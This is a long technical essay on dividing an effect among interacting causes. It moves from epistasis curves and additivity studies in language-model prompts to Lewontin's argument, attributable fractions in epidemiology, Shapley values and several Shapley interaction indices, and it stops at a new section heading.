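Dupic and colleagues object that a fitted curve needs a physical reason. Some experiments provide one. If an experiment measures the fraction of a protein that is bound to its target, the binding energy determines that fraction through a known curve, and energies should add. But in many of the 20 datasets the measurement was already an energy, so a curve fitted on top of it has no obvious meaning and may remove real interactions.

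They show with a simulation how easily this can happen. They gave 12 sites small additive effects and added just four pairwise interactions, with no curve. When they plotted the simulated values against the additive predictions, the points still followed a bend. An experimenter would naturally mistake the bend for a limit of the instrument and correct for it, which would hide the four interactions and distort the single effects.

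A nonlinear curve can absorb an interaction almost completely, as in the earlier example of an answer that needs three sentences. The answer has probability 0.90 with all three sentences and 0.05 otherwise. The S-curve of Park and colleagues fits these values almost perfectly with a floor of 0.05, a ceiling of 0.90, and a φ that starts at −25 and rises by 10 for each sentence. The predicted probability is 0.05 with no sentence or one, 0.056 with two and 0.894 with all three. This model contains no specific interactions, even though the three sentences clearly do not act independently. The same model fits an OR if φ starts at a different value.

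Park and colleagues checked whether their curve makes complex data look simple. They simulated a function with only three-way terms, placed it on a curve, and found that models with single effects and pairs correctly explained none of the variance. This doesn't rule out the problem for an AND, which also has average single effects. These make up two thirds of the variance for a pair at a keep rate of one half, and a steep curve can reproduce the rest of the AND from them.

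Park and colleagues and Dupic and colleagues interpret the same antibody dataset in opposite ways. It covers 65,536 variants of an antibody against influenza B, of which only 81 bind measurably. The effects of single mutations explain 1% of the variance without a nonlinear curve and 97% with one. Park and colleagues take this as evidence of a simple underlying architecture, hidden because most binding is too weak to measure. Dupic and colleagues take the same pattern as a sign of strong high-order epistasis, in which several mutations do nothing alone but produce binding together. The fit can't be used to choose between these interpretations, because almost all the variants that would distinguish gradual improvement from no improvement are below the limit of detection. A more sensitive measurement could reveal which is right.

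A prompt experimenter may be better off here if the model gives token probabilities. If it returns only text, and an incomplete set of sentences yields the answer in 0 of 100 runs, the experimenter has the same problem as the antibody researchers. With token probabilities, the experimenter can see whether each sentence raises the log-odds of the answer, say from −12 to −9 to −6, before the answer appears in any sample. Steady steps would support an additive hidden quantity, and a flat line followed by a jump would support an AND.

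A more flexible curve can account for more interactions. Suppose three features add 1, 2 and 4 to φ. Each of the eight combinations then has a different total, from 0 to 7, so a curve without restrictions could fit any eight outputs. A curve that only rises can't account for a crossover interaction. It also keeps the ranking of the features fixed, so if replacing A with B raises the output in one context, the same replacement can't lower it in any other. A single reversal larger than the measurement error therefore proves that there is a specific interaction, and it can be found without fitting a curve.

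*MoCHI* presents software that estimates a curve and specific pairwise interactions together. One of its test cases is a set of 3,072 variants of a human gene segment, scored by how often cells include the segment when they process the gene's RNA. The paper reports that the software can distinguish the curve from the interactions without prior hypotheses. That is reasonable for a smooth curve and a limited set of interactions, but the examples above show that it can't hold in general. The review *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* also gives two possible origins for such a curve, the hidden additive variable and many small interactions between particular mutations.

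Dupic and colleagues recommend four checks before applying a curve:

- whether there is reason to expect the measured quantity to be additive
- whether the measurements fall within the range of the instrument
- whether a specific interaction could be causing the bend
- whether the curve leads to a more concise model

In their antibody data, a logistic curve changed the order of the best model by at most one. The variants clustered at low and high values often shared particular mutations, which suggested specific causes rather than a measurement limit. When an instrument has a known floor, they prefer censored regression, which treats a value at the floor as "this low or lower" and leaves higher values unchanged.

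### Surrogate models of genomic networks

Geneticists have already applied these curves to neural networks. Genomic networks predict the activity of a stretch of DNA, such as how accessible it is to proteins in the cell. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduces SQUID, which explains such a network by fitting a simpler model to its predictions. As in a masking experiment, SQUID alters parts of one input and records how the output changes. It generates 100,000 variants of a DNA sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%, and runs the network on them. It then fits a hidden score, made up of single effects with or without pairwise effects, together with a curve and a description of how the predictions scatter around it. The user reads the explanation from the hidden score.

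One test used the seven-letter site TGAGTCA, where the protein AP-1 binds. Almost any two changes within the site reduced the network's prediction to near the background level, so further changes could barely lower it. For one sequence, a surrogate without a curve had an R² of 0.58 and SQUID had 0.86, and the advantage held across 50 sequences. SQUID's explanations of the same binding site also varied less across the genome than those of the standard methods.

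Seitz and colleagues describe SQUID as a generalisation of LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear model around a single input. The additive fits of Cohen-Wang and colleagues are closely related to LIME, but they use a fixed log-odds curve, whereas SQUID would estimate the curve. SQUID is still in use, and *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) lists it among the current methods for studying interactions between mutations.

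The better fit doesn't show that the network has an additive quantity inside it. A binding site that fails after two changes can also be described as a set of letters that work only together, and a curve can reproduce that interaction as easily as it did for the three sentences. This hardly matters for predicting the effects of new mutations, but it matters a good deal for finding out which letters depend on which.

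### Irrelevant details in a prompt

The largest test so far of additivity on log-odds in language models is *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026). They asked 16 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, three questions with two possible answers each: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model is conscious. Before each question they placed irrelevant text: a list of ten animals, a block of technical metadata, or a short story about a walk in which either the wording or the typing errors varied. The four kinds of text and three questions make 12 settings. In each setting, they ran every model on 12,000 random versions of the text and fitted an additive model to the log-odds, with one coefficient for each option in each position.

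The median R² on prompts left out of the fit was about 0.75. Values ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.99, with 90% of cases between 0.54 and 0.93. Not all of the unexplained variance in the median case comes from interactions, because errors in estimating the coefficients also lower R². The animal lists alone require 2,000 coefficients, one for each of 200 animals in each of ten positions.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem by running every combination. Boix-Adsera and Tessler used lists of ten animals with two options for each position, ran all 1,024 lists, and read the log-odds of 5 against 7 directly from the token scores. They repeated this with 16 different sets of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, main effects explained 87.3% of the variance on average, and adding pairwise interactions raised this to 96.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, main effects and pairwise interactions explained 95.2%. Lists of 12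 and 14 animals gave a similar pattern.

The measurements have no sampling noise, so the other 12.7% in Qwen2.5-7B is real interaction on the log-odds scale. The shares don't show whether a single nonlinear curve produces it. The saturating curve with five features gave fairly similar shares, 90.1% for single effects and 99.0% with pairs included, but it left only 1.0% for higher orders, compared with 3.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the random prompts, the measured log-odds of representative models lie close to a straight line when plotted against the additive prediction, which is evidence against a strong bend there. Applying the method of Sailer and Harms to the complete lists would test for such a curve directly.

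These results also come from a case that favours additivity. Boix-Adsera and Tessler deliberately chose details that neither tell the model what to answer nor give it any evidence, and most such details have weak effects. Weak effects tend to look additive on almost any smooth curve, as the five features did when they added 0.02 each. An instruction, or a document containing the answer, can move the log-odds much further and change what the rest of the prompt means. One copy of a fact also makes a second copy redundant, whereas one animal doesn't make another redundant. The 87.3% figure therefore can't be generalised to prompts whose parts bear on the question.

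### Two identity cues and a distance

Another study from the same month appears to show clear redundancy. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how hints about a user's identity change a model's film recommendations. The hints were things like a holiday or a piece of slang, and the conversation never stated the user's race, gender or age. Conversations with two kinds of hint contained two of each. For comparison, the team replaced one kind with neutral remarks and left the other unchanged. In the three models for which they quantified the result, the two kinds together shifted the recommendations 28 to 38% less than the sum of their separate shifts.

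Whether this counts as an interaction depends on how they measured the shift. They joined the plot descriptions of the five recommended films, converted the text to a vector with a language model trained to compare meanings, and did the same for a neutral conversation. The shift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This distance has no direction, and distances don't generally add even when the underlying movements do. Suppose each cue rotates the vector by 30 degrees. Each cue alone then gives a distance of 0.134, for a sum of 0.268. The joint distance is 0.50 if both rotations go the same way, 0.25 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. So even when the cues combine in the simplest possible way, the joint distance in this example can be anywhere from 0 to almost twice the sum.

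A second problem pushes the joint shift below the sum. Any change to a conversation can alter the list of films, even a change unrelated to identity, so two neutral conversations can be some distance apart. Yan and colleagues allow for this when they test whether a single cue has an effect, but they use the raw distances when they compare the joint shift with the sum. Suppose the distance between neutral conversations is 0.20 and each cue adds 0.10. The separate distances are then 0.30 each, which sum to 0.60, while the joint distance is 0.40. The joint distance is two thirds of the sum even though the cues don't interact. This effect is enough to explain the published result, though it doesn't rule out a real interaction.

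The same study has a measure that can be additive, the share of films in each list that GPT-4o classed as associated with a particular race, gender or age group. The team calculated the ordinary interaction contrast on these shares. For the first of the two kinds of cue, none of 90 contrasts was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the average was −0.0007. For the second kind, three of 90 were significant. Each condition had only 50 conversations with five films apiece, so the study could have missed moderate interactions.

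Comparing groups with one another did reveal a few specific interactions. In Llama-3-8B, replacing cues for a white user with cues for a Black user raised the share of race-associated films by 0.26 when the other cues suggested a woman, but by only 0.10 when they suggested a man. Only 12 of the 405 such differences tested were significant. Some of them may arise because the list has exactly five films, so a film chosen for one association often takes the place of a film with another.

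Yan and colleagues also looked inside the models and found a pattern that resembles global epistasis. The change in internal activity caused by two cues together was partly a weighted sum of the changes caused by each. In Llama-3-8B, the average weights for race and gender were 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 and 1. But across the models and pairs of cues, the weighted sum left 30 to 42% of the joint change unexplained, and the compression of the output was measured with the distance, so these results don't establish that the cues add up internally and a curve then compresses the output. Yan and colleagues leave open whether the nonlinearity arises in the unexplained part, in the later steps that produce the output, or in both.

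## Whether a joint effect can be divided among its causes

In the invented example, A and B don't interact on the log-odds scale, so the change is easy to divide there, with 64% credited to A and 36% to B. On the probability scale, 0.093 of the total gain of 0.203 appears only when both are present. Someone who cares how often the answer appears may still want to divide the total gain between A and B. In the AND case, no change of scale removes the interaction.

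### Lewontin's argument

The best-known argument against dividing a joint effect comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of an essay from 1974. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some outcomes result from several causes working together, as a person's height results from genes and environment.
2. A definite amount of an outcome belongs to one cause only if what that cause adds doesn't depend on the others.
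3. When causes interact, what each one adds does depend on the others.
4. So when causes interact, no definite amount of the outcome belongs to any one of them.

If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

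The third premise is close to a definition of interaction, so the argument depends mainly on the second. The philosopher Elliott Sober defended a similar position in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), using an example from physics in which the effect can be divided. When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, each would produce a certain acceleration alone, and the two accelerations add up to the actual one. A plant's height can't be divided this way, because a seed doesn't grow without soil and water, and soil and water don't produce a plant without a seed.

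Additivity alone would not be enough to divide the plant's height. If fertiliser added 10 cm to every variety, we could divide the difference between two plants into a part due to fertiliser and a part due to variety, but we couldn't say how much of one plant's height came from its genes. Prompt attribution avoids this problem because it divides a difference, the gain from v(∅) to v(A, B), but it still has to deal with the interaction between A and B.

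Lewontin's argument shows only that there is no fact about how much of the 0.203 is due to A. A still adds 0.08 without B and 0.173 with B, and both of these measured contrasts are facts about the model.

Geneticists often divide the variance in a population instead of the joint effect itself. Lewontin objects that this changes the question, and that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common, much as the results of random masking depend on the keep rate. The parts of the variance also don't behave like separate causes, because removing one source of variation can increase the total variance. Suppose an experimenter independently keeps each of two features, A and B, half the time, and the output is 1 if both are kept and 0 otherwise. The variance of the output is 0.1875. If the experimenter always keeps B, the variance rises to 0.25.

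### Phenylketonuria

The disease phenylketonuria comes close to a pure AND of genotype and diet. People with it inherit two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in most protein. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in their blood and damages the developing brain. *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity* uses phenylketonuria as an example of a disease that requires both a genotype and an environmental exposure.

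The two together have a severe effect. According to *Untreated PKU patients without intellectual disability*, 87.6% of untreated patients had an IQ below 40, and 0.6% had one above 80. Children who started a low-phenylalanine diet soon after birth had average IQs of 94 to 104 across the eleven studies reviewed in *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* (O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues, 2025).

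Changing the diet therefore prevents nearly all the severe damage, as would one working copy of the gene. Each cause accounts for about 100% of the damage by the removal test, but about 0% by the addition test, since neither the faulty genes nor ordinary food does this harm alone. Anyone who said the damage was 70% genetic would have to identify something in the child's body that made 70% right and 50% wrong. Neither the enzyme nor the food does that, which is good evidence for Lewontin's second premise.

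Measures based on variance can divide a joint effect among its causes, but the division changes with the population. Haworth and Davis (2014), in *From observational to dynamic genetics*, write that phenylketonuria went from 100% heritable to 0% heritable. The wording is loose, but the reasoning is sound. When everyone eats ordinary food, only genes separate the children who are harmed from those who aren't. Once every child with the faulty genes gets a low-phenylalanine diet, severe damage nearly disappears and there is little variation left for genes to explain, even though the genes do the same thing as before.

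In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) give a similar example about chickens that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one strain and calls the trait genetic. Another farmer, who owns only that strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, calls the trait environmental.

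Phenylketonuria only approximates an AND. In four of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, children in the comparison groups scored 5 to 13 points higher than treated patients, perhaps partly because the diet is hard to follow. *Psychiatric and Cognitive Aspects of Phenylketonuria* explains that high phenylalanine in a pregnant woman's blood damages the fetus, so a child can also be harmed without having the disease. These exceptions are small compared with the damage that requires both causes, so they don't provide a way to divide that damage.

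### Attributable fractions above 100%

Epidemiologists meet the same difficulty when they estimate how much of a disease each cause is responsible for. The attributable fraction of a cause is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it:

attributable fraction = (risk now − risk without the cause)/(risk now)

Rothman and Greenland work through invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

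| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among smokers who drink, the rate would fall from 12 to 3 without smoking, so smoking accounts for 75% of cases. It would fall to 4 without alcohol, so alcohol accounts for 67%. These fractions sum to more than 100% (142%) because both include the six cases in the interaction contrast, 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6, where 1 is the rate with neither exposure.

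Real estimates can sum to far more than 100%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) lists the shares of ischemic heart disease in the European Union that a global study attributed to each risk factor in 2019. Poor diet accounts for 56%, high blood pressure for 56% and high LDL cholesterol for 48%, and the full list sums to 269%. Interaction is only one reason for the excess. Another is that a poor diet causes disease partly by raising cholesterol, so the same case can count toward both.

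Rothman and Greenland reply that the fractions need not sum to 100% and their sum has no upper limit. If a case needs several causes, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so the case counts in the fraction for each. They describe a 1970s dispute in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left. Their argument holds only if each cancer has a single cause. The same mistake is possible with prompts. If deleting the instruction removes 80% of an effect, a document can still be responsible for more than 20%.

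Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, take the opposite view, that totals above 100% make no sense and need correcting. Rothman and Greenland have the better case as long as the question is how many cases we would prevent by removing one cause, because 75% and 67% are both correct answers to it. But those answers can't be added to find the effect of removing both. Plass and colleagues recommend a formula for this, which assumes that the causes act independently:

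combined fraction = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…

Here F₁ is the fraction for the first cause, F₂ for the second, and so on. For smoking and alcohol, the formula gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.333 = 92%, which is exact because the invented rates multiply. For the eleven heart disease factors, it gives about 97%. The formula doesn't divide the combined fraction among the causes.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. For prompts, the players are features and the earnings are the gain in the value function. The rule adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when each arrives, and averages over every possible order. For a feature A among n features,

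φ(A) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with A) − v(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out A

The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before A. With two features there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

- A gets ½(0.08 + 0.173) = 0.1265, or 62% of the gain
- B gets ½(0.03 + 0.123) = 0.0765, or 38%

A's share is the 0.08 it adds alone plus 0.0465, half the interaction of 0.093. B's share is 0.03 plus the other half. With more features, the rule divides every Möbius coefficient equally among the features involved, so each feature in a three-way interaction gets a third.

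The argument for this rule is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to the total gain.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal shares if each adds the same amount to every set of the other features.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

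In the example, the symmetry axiom forces the equal split. The gain is the sum of three simpler functions: 0.08 whenever A is present, 0.03 whenever B is present, and 0.093 only when both are. Additivity lets us divide each function separately. The dummy axiom and efficiency together assign all of the 0.08 to A and all of the 0.03 to B. In the third function, neither feature has any effect alone, so A and B are interchangeable, and symmetry assigns each of them half of the 0.093.

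Without symmetry, A could get any fraction of the interaction, and the other three axioms would still hold. A's share of the total could then be anywhere from 39% to 85%, which are the shares from adding A to the bare prompt and removing it from the full one. Researchers have also used rules that break additivity. Feldman (2007) derives two ways of weighting the orders from basic axioms. One treats all orders as equally likely, as Shapley did, and the other leads to a proportional division. Several studies of dementia, which *Have We Been Underestimating Modifiable Dementia Risk?* compares, divide the combined fraction in proportion to each factor's own attributable fraction. Applied to the invented example, such rules give quite different results:

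| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 62% | 38% |
| Total gain divided in proportion to what each adds alone | 73% | 27% |
| Total gain divided in proportion to what is lost on removing each | 58% | 42% |
| Whole interaction credited to A | 85% | 15% |
| Whole interaction credited to B | 39% | 61% |

All five rows use the same four probabilities, so we can't use those probabilities to determine which row is right. Nothing else about the model requires an equal split either. The model might use A to find a fact and B to determine whether to state it, and those two jobs have no common unit of measurement. Symmetry is reasonable as a rule of impartiality, since the outputs of a pure AND give no reason to favour either feature, but that is not evidence that each contributed half. For phenylketonuria, the Shapley value is 50% for genes and 50% for diet, and no biochemist could confirm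 or refute that split.

The Shapley value is therefore better understood as a convention for sharing credit than as a measurement. Some tasks need such a convention. *MaxShapley*, for example, is intended for search companies that pay websites for their part in an AI-written answer. Such a company must divide a fixed sum, and paying interchangeable sources equally is easy to defend. A developer looking for the cause of a wrong answer has no fixed sum to divide.

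### Average attributable fractions

Epidemiologists arrived at the same rule in the 1990s. In 1995 Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed removing risk factors one after another and averaging each factor's effect over every order, according to *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals* (Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2016). In the cancer example, removing smoking first prevents 75% of cases, and removing alcohol next prevents another 17%. If alcohol is removed first, it accounts for 67% and smoking for 25%. The averages are 50% for smoking and 42% for alcohol, which sum to the combined fraction of 92%. In 1997 Matthias Land and Gefeller connected this average with Shapley's theory in *A Game‐Theoretic Approach to Partitioning Attributable Risks in Epidemiology*.

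Ferguson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the method had not entered practice, and suggested three reasons: a lack of software, the amount of computation, and no general way to calculate confidence intervals. They offered a remedy for each. With 25 risk factors, they estimated that an exact calculation would take just over three years on a desktop computer, whereas averaging over 1,000 random orders took about two minutes. In their reanalysis of a survey of 4,270 people in Hordaland, Norway, smoking accounted for 35.0% of chronic cough, whether people lived in a town or the country for 12.7%, and dust or gas at work for 12.5%, for a total of 60.2%.

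Epidemiologists still don't agree on one rule. Plass and colleagues recommend the multiplicative formula without mentioning Shapley, and the dementia studies use proportional shares. Shapley values have also returned to epidemiology through machine learning. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, use them to explain a model's predictions of cholesterol and blood pressure for individual people, instead of dividing the cases in a population among causes. They also calculate a separate value for each pair of factors, so they don't have to include every interaction in the values for single factors.

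An average fraction may not equal the effect of any single change, and better software can't fix that. In the cancer example, smoking gets 50%, but if every smoker who drinks gave up smoking and went on drinking, 75% of their cases would disappear. If they had already given up alcohol, giving up smoking would prevent 25% of the original cases. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that if only one order of removal were possible, the fractions for that order would be the correct ones. They suggest giving more weight to plausible orders. Prompts sometimes have such an order. When a team adds a retrieved document to a system prompt it doesn't plan to change, the relevant number is the document's effect with that system prompt in place, and there is no reason to average it with the effect in an empty prompt.

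### Shapley values as explanations of a model

Machine learning researchers Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise related objections in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, beginning with how to calculate v when a feature is missing. If we fill the gap with values that usually accompany the remaining features, a feature the model ignores can get credit. Suppose the output depends only on A, and B is always a copy of A. Knowing B then tells us A, so each gets half the credit. If we fill the gap without regard to the other features, B correctly gets no credit, but the model has to process combinations that never occur in real data.

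Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the world it describes. Masking experiments on prompts are meant to explain the model, and they change the text directly, so a feature the model ignores gets no credit. But they can still produce unnatural inputs, as when deleting the sentence about Charlie made "He" refer to John.

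Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values don't provide what people usually want from an explanation, such as how to change the result. The invented example supports this, since A's share is 62% but deleting A loses 85% of the gain. The Shapley value was never meant to predict the effect of a deletion, so a user who wants to know what to delete needs a different number.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the others. They found classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value, and others in which a relevant feature has a value of zero. Two invented prompts show how both can happen:

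| Probability of the correct answer | Misleading document B, correction A | Two instructions that each reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A; B | 0.5; −0.5 | 0; 0 |

In the prompt with the misleading document, the correction guarantees the right answer, so B is irrelevant by the logical definition, and deleting it from the full prompt changes nothing. B still gets −0.5 because of the harm it would do without the correction. In the prompt with two reversals, deleting either instruction from the full prompt makes the answer wrong. Both instructions still get zero, because each does as much harm when added alone as it does good when added to the other, and the two effects cancel when averaged.

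The word "inadequacy" overstates how damaging these results are. The misleading document's score of −0.5 is a correct average over the two orders, and someone checking documents for safety might want to know about harm that a correction currently hides. The two zeros are harder to defend as an explanation, because a reader would conclude that neither instruction matters.

In later work with Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva kept Shapley's formula and changed the value function. One version gives a set of features a value of 1 if keeping them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The correction then gets 1 and the misleading document gets 0, which matches the logical definition. Each of the two reversing instructions gets ½, which correctly marks both as relevant. But the new value function turns their interaction into an AND, with a value of 1 only when both are kept, and symmetry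 again splits that value in half.

### What to report for two features

The safest way to report a two-feature interaction is to give all four outputs (with neither feature, with each alone and with both) and the number of runs for each. In epidemiology, Pearce and Greenland (2023) similarly call it essential, in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, to present the separate and joint effects instead of simply adding an interaction term to a regression.

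A shorter report can give each feature's own share and list the interaction separately, as in the earlier split of the excess risk into 39% for A, 15% for B and 46% for their interaction. A reader who also has the baseline and the total gain can recover all four outputs from these shares. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* uses a similar split for five causes of esophageal cancer, whose fractions sum to 115.8% when calculated separately. It assigns 41.9% of deaths to single factors, 32.7% to interactions and 25.4% to other causes, but this depends on several assumptions and requires 26 interaction terms.

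A reader can't recover the outputs from Shapley values alone. If A always added 0.1265 and B always added 0.0765, with no interaction, the shares would still be 62% and 38%, but deleting A would lose 62% of the gain instead of 85%. Anyone who has to publish a single share per feature should therefore name the rule and the scale, and report the interaction contrast beside the shares.

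## How the Shapley interaction indices differ

A prompt with two features has only one interaction contrast to report. When there are three or more, the contrast between features A and B can change with the rest of the prompt, so a single number for the pair has to be some kind of average. An interaction index is a rule that assigns such a number to every group of features. Game theorists have proposed several indices, which can give the same interaction different sizes and even opposite signs in the same data.

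The simplest test is a prompt with three features, A, B and C, where the output is 1 if the prompt keeps all three and 0 otherwise. The earlier question whose answer needed three sentences is the same case on a different scale.

### Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficient g(S) is the part of the output that appears only when the whole group S is present. Its formula is the same alternating sum that defines a reference-based coefficient in genetics, with the empty prompt in place of the wild type. In *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, Jansma (2025) derives epistasis, the interaction contrast used in epidemiology, and the synergy between players in a game from this formula. Jansma notes that geneticists commonly use the formula without linking it to Möbius.

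Adding the coefficients back up restores every output exactly:

v(T) = Σ g(S), summed over every subset S of T

In the invented two-feature example, the coefficients are 0.02, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.093, which sum to 0.223. In the three-feature test, g(A, B, C) is 1 and the other seven coefficients are 0. The indices differ in how much of that 1 they assign to pairs and single features.

### Two averages of the contrast

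Let Δ(S | T) be the contrast for group S when the prompt also keeps the features in T. In the test, Δ(A, B | ∅) is 0 and Δ(A, B | C) is 1, because A and B interact only when the prompt includes C.

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, is a weighted average of these contrasts:

I(S) = Σ [|T|! (n − |S| − |T|)!/(n − |S| + 1)!] × Δ(S | T), summed over every set T that shares no feature with S

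The weights give each size of background the same total, so all the backgrounds with one other feature together count as much as the background with none, or as all those with two. For a single feature, the index is the Shapley value. For the pair A and B in the test, each of the two backgrounds has weight 1/2, so the pair gets 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Each single feature gets 1/3.

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every background the same weight, whatever its size:

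I(S) = (1/2^(n − |S|)) Σ Δ(S | T), summed over the same sets T

The pair again has two backgrounds and gets 1/2. A single feature changes the output on one background out of four, so it gets 1/4. The two indices first give pairs different scores when four features work only together, with each pair getting 1/3 from the Shapley index and 1/4 from the Banzhaf index.

Both indices keep three of Shapley's axioms, extended to groups of features. They are linear in the value function, treat interchangeable features alike, and give zero to any group containing a feature that never changes the output. Both also follow a recursive rule, under which the score of A and B together is A's score when B is always present minus A's score when B is always absent. In the test, A's Shapley value is 1/2 when B is always present and 0 when B is always absent, so the pair's score is 1/2.

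The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency, the axiom that makes the scores sum to the total gain. In the test, its scores for the single features, the pairs and the triple sum to 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5, though the output rises by only 1. For ten features that work only together, the sum is 186. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) object in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that the Shapley interaction index therefore exaggerates interactions. As with attributable fractions, this is a fault only if someone adds the scores up. The score for a pair of features A and B still correctly measures how much keeping B changes the effect of A, on average.

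### Three indices that sum to the output

The efficient indices need one more setting, the order of explanation, which is the size of the largest group of features they score. An index of order 2 scores only single features and pairs, so those scores must also include the effects of interactions among three or more features.

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues puts all of it into the largest groups. For order k,

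- I(S) = g(S) if S has fewer than k features
- I(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ(S | T)/(n − 1 choose |T|) if S has exactly k features

Here (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. For a pair in the test, this gives (2/3) × (0/1 + 1/2) = 1/3, and each single feature gets g(A) = 0. We can get the same 1/3 by adding the features in random order and averaging the contrast between A and B just before either A or B is added. The contrast is 1 if C has already been added, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0 otherwise.

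Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, instead start from the Shapley interaction index and correct the smaller groups so that the total comes out right. Their n-Shapley values follow a recursion:

- Φⁿ(S) = I(S), the Shapley interaction index, if S has exactly n features
- Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B(n − |S|) Σ I(S with K), summed over every set K that brings S up to n features, if S has fewer

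In this formula, n is the order of explanation and the B terms are the Bernoulli numbers, with B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6 and so on. At order 2, each pair in the test still scores 1/2. Each single feature scores its Shapley value minus half the sum of its two pair scores, or 1/3 − ½ × (½ + ½) = −1/6.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as a regression. They choose the scores whose sums best predict the output of every masked prompt. The fit must be exact for the empty and the full prompt. The squared error for any other set T has a weight proportional to

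(n − 1)/[(n choose |T|) × |T| × (n − |T|)]

The solution for order ℓ is

I(S) = g(S) + (−1)^(ℓ − |S|) × [|S|/(ℓ + |S|)] × (ℓ choose |S|) × Σ [(|U| − 1 choose ℓ)/(|U| + ℓ − 1 choose ℓ + |S|)] g(U)

where the sum runs over every set U that contains S and has more than ℓ features. In the test, the only such set is {A, B, C}. With ℓ = 2, a pair gets (2/4) × 1 × (1/1) = 1/2, and a single feature gets −(1/3) × 2 × (1/4) = −1/6.

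Solving the regression directly confirms these values. Let each single feature score s and each pair p. An exact fit to the full prompt requires 3s + 3p = 1. The prediction is s with one feature and 2s + p = s + 1/3 with two. The correct value is 0 in both cases, so the regression minimizes s² + (s + 1/3)², which gives s = −1/6 and p = 1/2.

Tsai and colleagues also describe Faith-Banzhaf, which gives every masked prompt the same weight and does not require an exact fit for any of them. The table shows all the scores for the test and the predictions from adding up the scores of the features and pairs that a prompt keeps.

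| Index, without the triple | Each feature | Each pair | Predicted with one kept | With two | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Möbius | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 9/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
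| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (baseline 1/8) | −1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

The n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap agree here only because there are three features. With four features that have an effect only when all four are present, n-Shapley values give each pair 1/3 and each feature −1/4, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

### Why pairs get credit for what no pair does

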